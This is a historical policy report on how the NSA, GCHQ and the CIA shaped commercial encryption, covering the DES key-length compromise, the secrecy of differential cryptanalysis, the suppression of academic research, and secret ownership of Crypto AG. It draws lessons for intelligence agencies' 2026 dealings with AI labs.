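# Security agencies and private technology firms: what the history of cryptography suggests for AI labs

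## What signals intelligence agencies do and why commercial encryption concerns them

A signals intelligence agency is a state body that intercepts and decrypts communications. The best known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. For some decades after the Second World War, such agencies did most of the research on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Private companies took up this research in the 1970s. Since then the agencies have tried to shape what those companies sell, through standards, secret ownership, export rules, technical help and demands for access. In 2026 the NSA took on a similar role with the companies that build the most capable AI models, testing models before their release and advising on what developers may disclose. The history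 of encryption offers evidence of how such arrangements turn out.

### One agency, two missions

NSA and GCHQ have a dual mission of intercepting communications and protecting them. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency's own account of its work, covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. In Britain, the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ the functions of monitoring or interfering with signals and equipment and of advising on cryptography. The advice goes to the armed forces and the government and, where GCHQ sees fit, to other organisations or the general public.

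For a long time, signals intelligence agencies could break foreign codes and protect their own government's communications with little conflict between the two jobs. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* gives the example of two wartime cipher machines, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA. Allied codebreakers could attack Enigma without weakening SIGABA because each side used its own equipment. Today governments all over the world run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Windows. The agency can use it to read a foreign ministry's files, or it can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everyone, including the foreign ministry. As long as the agency keeps quiet, every American office that runs Windows remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

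The agencies acknowledge the conflict. GCHQ (2018) stated publicly that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds, and published its procedure for deciding. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, a page from the office that oversees British surveillance powers, the decision depends on whether keeping the flaw secret brings a "clear and overriding national security benefit". Ian Levy, then technical director of GCHQ's defensive arm, made the best case for keeping both missions in one agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes him as saying that disclosure is the default, and that if the defenders left GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would keep hunting for flaws and the defenders would be less likely to see them. This is a real advantage, but an outsider who takes the agency's advice cannot easily tell which mission that advice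 serves.

### Keys and the cost of trying them all

A key is a secret string of bits (0s and 1s), and key length is the number of bits in it. Anyone without the key can try every possible one, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, a history of the NSA's dealings with private communications, reports that a personal computer of the early 1990s could break a 40-bit key in about a month. If that month covers all 1.1 trillion possible keys, the computer tried roughly 420,000 a second.

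| Key length | Possible keys | Time at 420,000 keys a second | Time at a trillion keys a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | a month | about a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 5,400 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 2.5 × 10²⁵ years | about 10¹⁹ years |

(These are times for the full search. On average the right key turns up halfway through.)

The 56-bit row is the most interesting politically. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, used keys of this length. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as much work as searching all 40-bit keys. That is too much for one person with one computer, but possibly affordable for a state that can buy tens of thousands of computers or build special chips. At 128 bits, no budget is large enough. Arguments over key length are therefore often about who can afford the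 search.

Key length measures strength only if the algorithm is otherwise sound, since a mathematical shortcut can make trying every key unnecessary. The figures in the table also don't apply to public-key cryptography, where a published key encrypts and a private one decrypts. This lets strangers exchange secrets, but an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of guessing the key. RSA, an early public-key system, therefore needs keys of a thousand bits or more, while elliptic-curve systems reach similar strength with keys about a tenth as long.

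Governments also have ways of dealing with encryption that avoid the search altogether:

- A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way to read protected data without the user's key.
- Under key escrow, a third party holds keys that the government can obtain under legal authority, such as a court order.
- An export control requires a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national.

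Post-quantum cryptography, a newer term, means encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break the public-key systems now in common use. The NSA (2026) announced measures on 1 October to help move national security systems to these methods.

### How a standard comes about

Two products can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same algorithm in the same way, so a standard specifies the algorithm and how to use it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, writes federal encryption standards. The process has varied a good deal in how open it is. When it is open, NIST invites candidate algorithms, cryptographers try to break them, NIST publishes a draft for comment, and the Secretary of Commerce approves the result as a Federal Information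 Processing Standard.

Formally, such a standard applies only to the government's own computer systems, but it can determine what companies must build into products for federal agencies and their contractors. Landau notes that foreign governments and industry groups often adopt it too. Most buyers cannot judge a cipher, so they rely on official approval. Whoever influences the federal standard therefore influences products even where the US government has no authority. The NSA understood this, and a classified budget document leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, lists an aim to "shape the worldwide commercial cryptography marketplace" so that the agency could break commercial encryption more easily. Bernstein, a critic of the agency, quotes the passage in his lecture *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*.

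NIST needed the NSA's help to evaluate encryption algorithms. When NIST first asked for one in 1973, the NSA was the only government agency able to judge the proposals. By Landau's account, NIST's own expertise was still limited in 1997, when it opened a competition for a successor. NIST ran that competition in public, and the NSA tested the candidates for security and speed.

In September 1984 the Reagan administration issued a directive that put the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent, in charge of securing its contractors' computer systems, even those of contractors who did no secret work. According to an internal NSA memorandum, the directive went further, making the NSA's director responsible for the security of all US information systems and removing the Bureau of Standards from the task. The memorandum, quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an archive page by the privacy group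 EPIC, also describes the directive as "engineered" by the NSA.

Congress reversed this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988 and gave the Bureau responsibility for standards protecting sensitive but unclassified federal data. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate" and to follow NSA guidelines only as far as the Bureau found them suitable. The President could overrule a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees promptly.

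Fourteen months later, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how to carry out the law (reprinted in Schneier, 1996, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*). NIST agreed to request the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques", a much broader commitment than the law's "where appropriate". A working group of three people from each agency would review new security techniques before public disclosure to ensure that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not resolve an issue within 60 days, either could refer it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, who could pass it on to the President. Nothing could proceed until the issue was settled. This rule applied equally to both agencies, but in practice a freeze hurts the agency that wants to publish a standard and benefits the one that does not.

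The congressional audit office raised the problem with a House subcommittee within weeks. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) said the document appeared to give the NSA "more than the consultative role" that the Act intended. It also seemed to allow a presidential veto before publication without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST answered that the review covered only proposed research projects. Socolar replied that the NSA could still cause significant delay, but acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce and that NIST might hold its own in practice.

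NIST wanted a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and favoured the RSA algorithm. RSA can also encrypt, and the NSA did not want it to spread. In July 1990, after the two agencies' joint working group had met 18 times in 13 months, two NIST officials wrote to their director that the issues "aren't technical, they're policy". The complaint comes from NIST, but the minutes Landau cites support it. The group became more helpful after September 1997, when an official from the NSA's defensive directorate became its co-chair. Until then, people from the interception side had filled the post. The memorandum had not changed, but much depended on which side of the NSA the delegate came from.

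### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's answer to the conflict between its missions is known in the agency as NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". As Buchanan describes it, the United States should close weaknesses that others could exploit and may leave open those that only it can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption flaw that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. In his view, neither law nor ethics compels the agency to patch such a flaw, and the agency may try to use it.

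The argument is sound if three demanding conditions hold. The United States must have capabilities its rivals lack, whether through computing power, secret knowledge, cables that cross American territory or legal power over American companies. The agency must judge the size of that advantage correctly, even though rivals hide their own capabilities. And it must keep the method secret. According to internal NSA documents that Buchanan cites, an adversary who learns what the agency can break can avoid using it, even without knowing how the method works.

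The gap must also last as long as the weak product stays in use, or longer if the data stay sensitive. Hospital records, for example, may need protection for 25 years. The gap can close as computing gets cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, an attacker with the same budget can break a key one bit longer every two years. An attacker who can break a 40-bit key today could then break a 56-bit key 32 years from now.

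AI makes the argument harder to sustain for software flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic's Mythos model chained four vulnerabilities to break through a web browser's defences, work that Anthropic says would have taken experts weeks. Attackers and defenders can now automate the search for such flaws, so many people in 2026 may be able to find a flaw that took an agency rare skill to find in 2015. Restricting access to the strongest models offers only limited protection, because Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the coming surge of discoveries requires changes to how the US government decides which flaws to keep secret.

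### What an agency wants from an AI lab

In this report, an AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Training them is expensive, but copying them costs very little and gives whoever does it the whole model.

Intelligence agencies have a use for such models because they collect far more than their staff can read. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency also wants to test models, because one that finds software flaws changes what both its adversaries and its own operators can do. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency already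 has a key part in a voluntary government testing programme under Executive Order 14409. NIST has a civilian AI testing body, so the two agencies of the 1989 memorandum are again working on the same technology. That body was earlier named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by October 2026 the NSA (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

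Signals intelligence agencies also have a protective role. A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model, but it can get part of the way without them through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports a joint warning by the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency about distillation by six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) by querying American models.

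### Three questions for each case

The first question about any dealing between an agency and a company is what security it provided and against whom, because a cipher may protect data from thieves but not from the agency.

Capture means that one organization shapes its decisions to serve another's interests. It can happen to either side, as when a company weakens a product at an agency's request or officials go easy on a supplier they cannot do without. Taking good advice is not capture, so the evidence that matters is a decision that would have gone the other way without the pressure. By that test, the working group's minutes are stronger evidence than the wording of the 1989 memorandum.

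The last question is what trust was lost. A trust cost is the loss of users, customers or allies who suspect that a product or standard serves an intelligence agency. They may leave even if the suspicion is wrong. This loss is hard to measure, and sales are a poor gauge of how much people care about security. Landau recalls that BlackBerry's secure phones had 51% of the North American smartphone market in 2009 but lost it to less secure rivals with more apps.

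## The Data Encryption Standard and NSA pressure on academic research, 1973 to 1982

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) asked for a single cipher to protect all the government's unclassified computer data. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which by the early 1990s was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. The NSA helped to strengthen the cipher's internal tables, and it persuaded IBM, the designer, to shorten the key. Outsiders knew that the agency had been involved but not what it had done, and for years many suspected it had sabotaged the tables as well as the key. Over the same period, university researchers began to publish ideas about encryption that the NSA considered secret, and the agency looked for ways to stop them.

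### How NBS found its cipher

The May 1973 notice drew few responses, so NBS issued another in August 1974. Dickie George, an NSA official, recalled that the second notice drew three submissions, two of them acceptable. One used a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. George thought it was secure but said managing the keys would have been "horrendous". That left IBM's submission. George also said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency had not entered its own cipher because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust".

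IBM had a cipher to offer because Lloyds Bank in London had asked it in 1971 how to secure cash dispensers. IBM supplied Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel, and a group under Walter Tuchman then developed the idea further for use in banking generally. According to a declassified internal history that the NSA wrote in the late 1990s, the agency started developing its own algorithm after the 1973 call for algorithms drew a poor response. When Howard Rosenblum, one of the NSA's deputy directors, heard about Tuchman's project, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher jointly.

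The NSA was divided over whether to help NBS. Those responsible for interception thought a good commercial cipher would probably spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was stealing information on a large scale from the telephone calls of American officials and defence contractors, which was a reason to improve protection at home. Those who wanted to help won, and the agency then discussed what the historian calls "minimizing the damage". A standard also had some appeal for the interceptors, because a single dominant cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the agency with fewer ciphers to worry about.

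### Sixteen rounds and eight tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, or eight characters. It splits them into two 32-bit halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. In each round the cipher scrambles one half together with part of the key, combines the result with the other half using an operation called XOR, and then swaps the halves. XOR works bit by bit, giving 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. Applying the same XOR twice undoes it, so anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards and recover the message.

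The scrambling depends on eight substitution tables called S-boxes, each of which takes in six bits and puts out four. These tables are the only part of DES that is not linear, since everything else copies, moves or XORs bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, every bit of the encrypted text would be a XOR of certain message bits and key bits. An attacker with a few messages and their encrypted versions could then find the key by solving simultaneous equations with 56 unknowns, one for each bit of the key.

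NBS published the tables, but nobody published the rules used to design them. In September 1976, NBS held a workshop where outside experts could examine the mathematics of the proposed cipher and question its design. *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), the bureau's report on the meeting, records that they found the algorithm sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) of its inquiry into the affair, IBM answered that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it. To a suspicious reader, this suggested a trap door, a weakness in the tables that only the NSA knew how to use.

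### Differential cryptanalysis

The sensitive information was a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. Suppose an attacker can choose any messages and have them encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. He follows the difference between two messages through the sixteen rounds, because the unknown key bits that enter at every S-box prevent him from following a single message.

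Suppose that four bits of one message are 0110 and the bits in the same position in another are 0011. They differ in the second and fourth places. XORing both with the key bits 1010 gives 1100 and 1001, which differ in the same two places, as they would with any other key bits. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two values entering an S-box without knowing either value.

The output difference is less certain. An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which make 32 pairs with any given difference. In a perfectly even S-box, two of those pairs would produce each of the 16 possible output differences, but real S-boxes are uneven. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first S-box of DES. When two inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 output differences occur, and eight of the 32 pairs produce the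 same one, 0010. An attacker who guesses 0010 will therefore be right a quarter of the time.

The attacker uses the predicted output difference to work out what difference enters the next round, makes another prediction, and so on through the cipher. The probability that every prediction holds is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box where the inputs differ. Nearly every pair of messages departs from the predictions somewhere, but with enough pairs, a few will follow them to the end. The attacker can pick these out because their encrypted versions differ in the predicted way. Each one reveals part of the key, because he can see what entered the last round and knows what difference should have come out of the S-boxes, and only some values of the key bits fit both. A few such pairs usually determine those bits, and he can find the rest by trial.

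For DES, the best known path has differences entering three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. The outputs of all three S-boxes must not differ, which happens with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, or about 1 in 234 combined. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack in the early 1990s, found ways around the first and last few rounds, so the path has to hold for only twelve of the sixteen. Differences enter the S-boxes in six of those twelve rounds, so the whole path holds about once in 234⁶ attempts. That is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 2 to the power 47.2, which matches Biham and Shamir's estimate of the number of chosen messages needed to break the full cipher.

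In practice, Biham and Shamir's attack is much harder to carry out than trying all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. It looked like a large improvement because there are about 450 times as many keys as messages the attack needs. But an attacker can search keys on his own computers, whereas this attack requires the victim's machine to encrypt over a thousand terabytes of data chosen by the attacker. At a million messages a second, this would take five years.

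In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, disclosed that the team had known about the attack by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had chosen the tables to resist it. One of their rules was that no output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the example above is the worst they allowed. Another rule was that two inputs that differ in a single bit must give outputs that differ in at least two, which spreads the difference to more S-boxes in the next round. They also kept down the combined probability for three neighbouring S-boxes, the path that Biham and Shamir later used. That probability enters the calculation six times, so if the designers had let it double, an attacker would have needed only one sixty-fourth as many messages.

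Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone could check his rules against the published tables, and outside researchers had already worked out several of them by reverse engineering. He also admitted that, as far as he could remember, the team had only a partial rule against the kind of attack used in Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, another new method. Matsui's attack needed less text than Biham and Shamir's and did not require the attacker to choose the text, but Coppersmith still considered it much harder than trying all the keys.

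The team kept quiet because differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers besides DES. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided that publishing the design rules would reveal the attack and lose the United States an advantage over other countries. The NSA had helped to strengthen the tables, but because of the secrecy, neither it nor IBM could show this for sixteen years to anyone who suspected the agency of weakening them.

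### The price of 56 bits

Suspicion of the key length was better founded. While the NSA was helping IBM strengthen the tables, it was also pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. The NSA history describes the aim as a question of whether a standard could withstand everything except a massive brute-force attack, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by very expensive means.

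The two changes make sense together. Strong tables meant that attackers had to try the keys one by one, and a shorter key made that search feasible for an organisation with enough money. This is the "nobody but us" argument applied to a public standard. Banks would be safe from thieves and competitors, while the few states able to build the right machine could still break the codes. This would work only as long as the machine was too expensive for anyone else.

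Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in a 1977 paper, which they had circulated in draft before NBS adopted the standard, that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. It would have to test 830 billion keys a second to try them all in that time. Spread over the machine's working life, the cost came to $5,000 a key, and they expected better chips to reduce that to $50 within about ten years. The NSA replied that the same search would take "something like 91 years" instead of one day, which made it about 30,000 times as expensive.

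| Estimate or machine | Cost | Time per key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBS officials, 1976, with the bureau's existing computers | none given | 17,000 years |
| Most participants at an NBS workshop, 1976 | $10–12 million | 6 months to 10 years |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $20 million | about a day |
| NSA reply to Diffie and Hellman | none given | 91 years |
| Michael Wiener's design, as updated in 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes |
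| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 (built) | $250,000 | a few days |

Bernstein, the cryptographer who quoted the NSA's leaked budget, compared the two forecasts with what happened in a 2022 post on the cr.yp.to blog, *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*. He estimated that Diffie and Hellman's figures implied a price of about $1 a key by 1997, and the NSA's about $30,000. Wiener, a cryptographer who had published a detailed design for a search machine, put it at $13. By that measure, Diffie and Hellman's figure was too low by a factor of 13, and the NSA, which had the country's best codebreakers, was too high by a factor of more than 2,000. Bernstein was suing the US government when he wrote the post and does not pretend to be neutral, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

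In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the question by building a machine and finding a key in public. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, searching every key takes a little over nine days, and on average the key turns up in half that time. The same machine would have needed six and a half years to search every key of 64 bits, the length IBM began with, and 52 minutes to search every key of 48 bits, the length the NSA had asked for.

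DES was adequate for a bank in 1977. A thief could not afford to spend $20 million on breaking it, and most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted thought it more than adequate for five to ten years. The NSA itself recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. But DES stayed in use far longer than ten years. In 1987 the NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but the banks had invested heavily in DES equipment and asked to keep it. NBS recertified the cipher in 1988 over the NSA's objections, and DES remained a federal standard until 2005. Its key was long enough to stop thieves, though not states, for only about 20 of those 28 years.

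### What the Senate committee reported

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began investigating the NSA's role late in 1977. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere, wrote a classified study, and in April 1978 published a four-page summary that largely cleared the agency. The committee and the NSA's historian agree that the NSA persuaded IBM to use a shorter key, but they disagree on most of the other important points.

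According to the committee, the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", IBM made all the important decisions, and the agency "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". The summary omits the agency's request for 48 bits and its reason for wanting a shorter key, so the NSA appears to have been giving advice about what customers needed. The historian, by contrast, writes that the agency had deliberately considered how weak the cipher should be and "unquestionably exercised an influential role in the algorithm". He also writes that it worked closely with IBM on the S-boxes, where the committee found only that the NSA had "indirectly assisted". Coppersmith gives IBM most of the credit for the S-boxes, and the record on that point remains unclear.

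The historian is the more reliable source on the key length, because he was writing for colleagues with security clearances and contradicted his own agency's public position. In a speech in January 1979, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Many years later he gave Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) an account much closer to the historian's, saying that the agency wanted encryption good enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from "a country with a dedicated effort and capability". IBM would probably have kept a 64-bit key without the NSA's pressure, so the agency did change a company's product to make interception easier. But IBM gave up only half of what the agency asked for, and it kept a cipher that nobody could break in practice by a shortcut.

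### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In November 1976, while NBS was still preparing to adopt DES, Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", the first public account of public-key cryptography. The following year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into the RSA system. MIT offered a technical report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests.

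The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. Hellman had asked the agency's staff which areas of research he should avoid, but they would not tell him.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that cryptography fell under arms export regulations, so authors might need government approval before publishing. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect", he wrote. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

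Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him in court, but that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer recommended that Hellman, who had tenure, present the papers of his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The students wanted to give their own talks but changed their minds after speaking to their families. In October they stood silently on the stage while Hellman spoke, and the government took no action. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had stopped sending out their RSA report when they heard of the letter, but they later resumed.

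The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, and the NSA's historian agrees. But the historian adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion, and that the NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". This is hard to reconcile with the committee's finding that the government had not harassed scientists, directly or indirectly.

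Patent law gave the agency more power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency could require the Patent Office to keep a patent application secret if in his opinion disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reported that between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders had been in force at any one time for most of the preceding two decades, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors could in theory claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945.

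Most of these orders covered government work or the applications of large companies, which had little reason to object. In 1978 the NSA had orders imposed on two outsiders who had reason to object. George Davida, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later he learned that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how it worked. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received an order for an inexpensive voice scrambler that he and his partners planned to sell.

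Nicolai's case had divided the NSA, according to an internal agency article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and defensive directorates opposed a secrecy order, and Rosenblum pointed out that the scrambler used well-known techniques already in the public domain. The operations directorate wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested it. Both inventors protested, newspapers took up their cases, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. The orders had kept the two inventions secret for a few months, but they also made both far better known than they would otherwise have been.

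### From threats to voluntary review

Inman had become director in July 1977, around the time Meyer sent his letter. A panel of senior NSA staff offered him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or seek voluntary cooperation. He tried the law first. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with five-year prison sentences for anyone who disobeyed. The bill had no chance in Congress. President Carter had just given the Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, responsibility for encryption that protected unclassified information outside national defence.

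Inman then went to see his critics. At Berkeley he spent an hour with hostile faculty members in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked them to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth about the danger and to say how they would deal with it. According to the NSA historian, the mood changed at once, and the two sides began to discuss compromises. In January 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He argued that uncontrolled publication carried serious dangers for the country and asked for a dialogue, but warned that the government might sometimes have to impose restrictions.

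Meanwhile the NSA was trying to influence research grants. In the spring of 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work. The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but said it would ignore any objection given without reasons. The right to comment gave the NSA little protection. It had already read Rivest's proposal for the work that led to RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was so general that nobody "spot[ted] the threat".

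In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared that NSA money would lead to secrecy and refused it. Wallerstein (1982) describes the settlement in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The NSF paid for Adleman's research, but he had to show the foundation anything that might need classification and wait up to sixty days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording, and his grant did not come through until September 1981.

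The voluntary system came out of a study group that the American Council on Education formed in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance and they did not feel able to judge how much secrecy the country needed. Under the plan they recommended in 1981, an author could send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part, and authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

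Hellman voted for the plan. Davida was the only member to vote against it, and he wrote a minority report. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about real systems, and that voluntary review could become a first step towards compulsion.

His fear did not come true. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a good part of the field's output, since researchers were publishing fewer than 100 a year on the subject. It found a national security problem in two, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached agreement. The agency also helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from one of his patent applications, and he thanked it. It began funding unclassified research itself, and Hellman was among the first to apply.

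The NSA may have objected to few papers because it was reasonable, or because authors with something alarming to publish did not send it to the agency. The agency worried about the second possibility and told Wallerstein's panel that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering. A law-review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure and argued for legislation. The system nevertheless lasted about ten years, until commercial uses of encryption multiplied and, in Inman's words, it "fell apart".

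The model is now a precedent for the 2026 request that AI labs pause work, but Wallerstein was cautious about copying it in other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and a single agency that understood their papers and had a direct use for them. Few papers raised security concerns. In most sciences, he thought, the government would find it much harder to tell which papers were dangerous.

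### What secrecy delayed

The NSA had a particular reason to resent the RSA paper. Its historian notes that the method "had been discovered within the cryptologic community five years earlier" and was still secret. The discovery came from GCHQ, where James Ellis showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ did not make this work public until 1997.

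Secrecy kept public-key cryptography from the public for about four to six years. The delay was no longer than that because, by the mid-1970s, people outside the intelligence agencies wanted the same thing. Diffie and Hellman saw that computers were beginning to communicate with each other and that strangers using them would need a way to exchange keys.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer, from 1974 until about 1990. One likely reason is that DES, the cipher academics studied most, had tables designed to resist it, so anyone who came close to the idea would have seen little reward. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, apparently without knowing about the attack. A researcher broke an early version in 1988 by comparing the encryptions of related messages, and another broke a newer version in 1990 with the full method. The NSA would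 have seen this weakness in a foreign cipher as a benefit of keeping quiet, but it left NTT's customers relying on a cipher that at least two organisations in the United States already had the means to attack.

Weak demand and NSA influence over federal standards were the main limits on the use of encryption. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and companies took up the new methods much more slowly than he had feared: "You had a supply but no demand for it." The NSA also found that it could slow adoption without stopping publication. In 1982 NBS asked for proposals for a public-key standard, for which RSA was an obvious candidate, then shelved the plan at the NSA's request.

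Hellman argued to Stanford's lawyer in 1977 that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. Inman eventually agreed. After hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he could decide again, he would worry less about the harm to interception and ask how soon researchers could make good encryption available to industry.

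## Crypto AG, a cipher-machine company secretly owned by intelligence agencies

The NSA had to bargain with IBM to shorten the DES key, and it got half the reduction it wanted. American intelligence also bargained for years with Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm. They called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

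The evidence comes largely from the owners' two internal histories, which journalists obtained. Gizmodo dates the CIA's to 2004 and the German one to 2008. The GPDel, a committee of the Swiss parliament, got its own copy of the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepts the document as genuine but notes that some of its details about Switzerland are wrong. The fullest public account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two specialists who advised the journalists and worked from both histories.

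### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, made his fortune by selling the US Army a portable cipher machine in the Second World War. He became friends with William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker. After the war most countries used Hagelin's machines, and the Americans could read many of the messages encrypted on them. By 1950 he was working on a new model, the CX-52, that would defeat the Americans' codebreaking methods.

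Friedman proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell secure machines only where Washington approved. The NSA's predecessor rejected the plan twice because it did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as if the deal existed anyway, passing on details of his customers and sending Friedman a prototype. In 1952 he opened Crypto AG in Zug, where taxes were lower and export rules looser than in Sweden. His understanding with the newly founded NSA remained unwritten, and he kept to it only while business was good. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the list of forbidden buyers.

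The CIA put the arrangement in writing in November 1960. Hagelin received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. A few years later the NSA began designing the ciphers for the firm's next machines, so the agencies could now supply weak machines as well as withhold strong ones.

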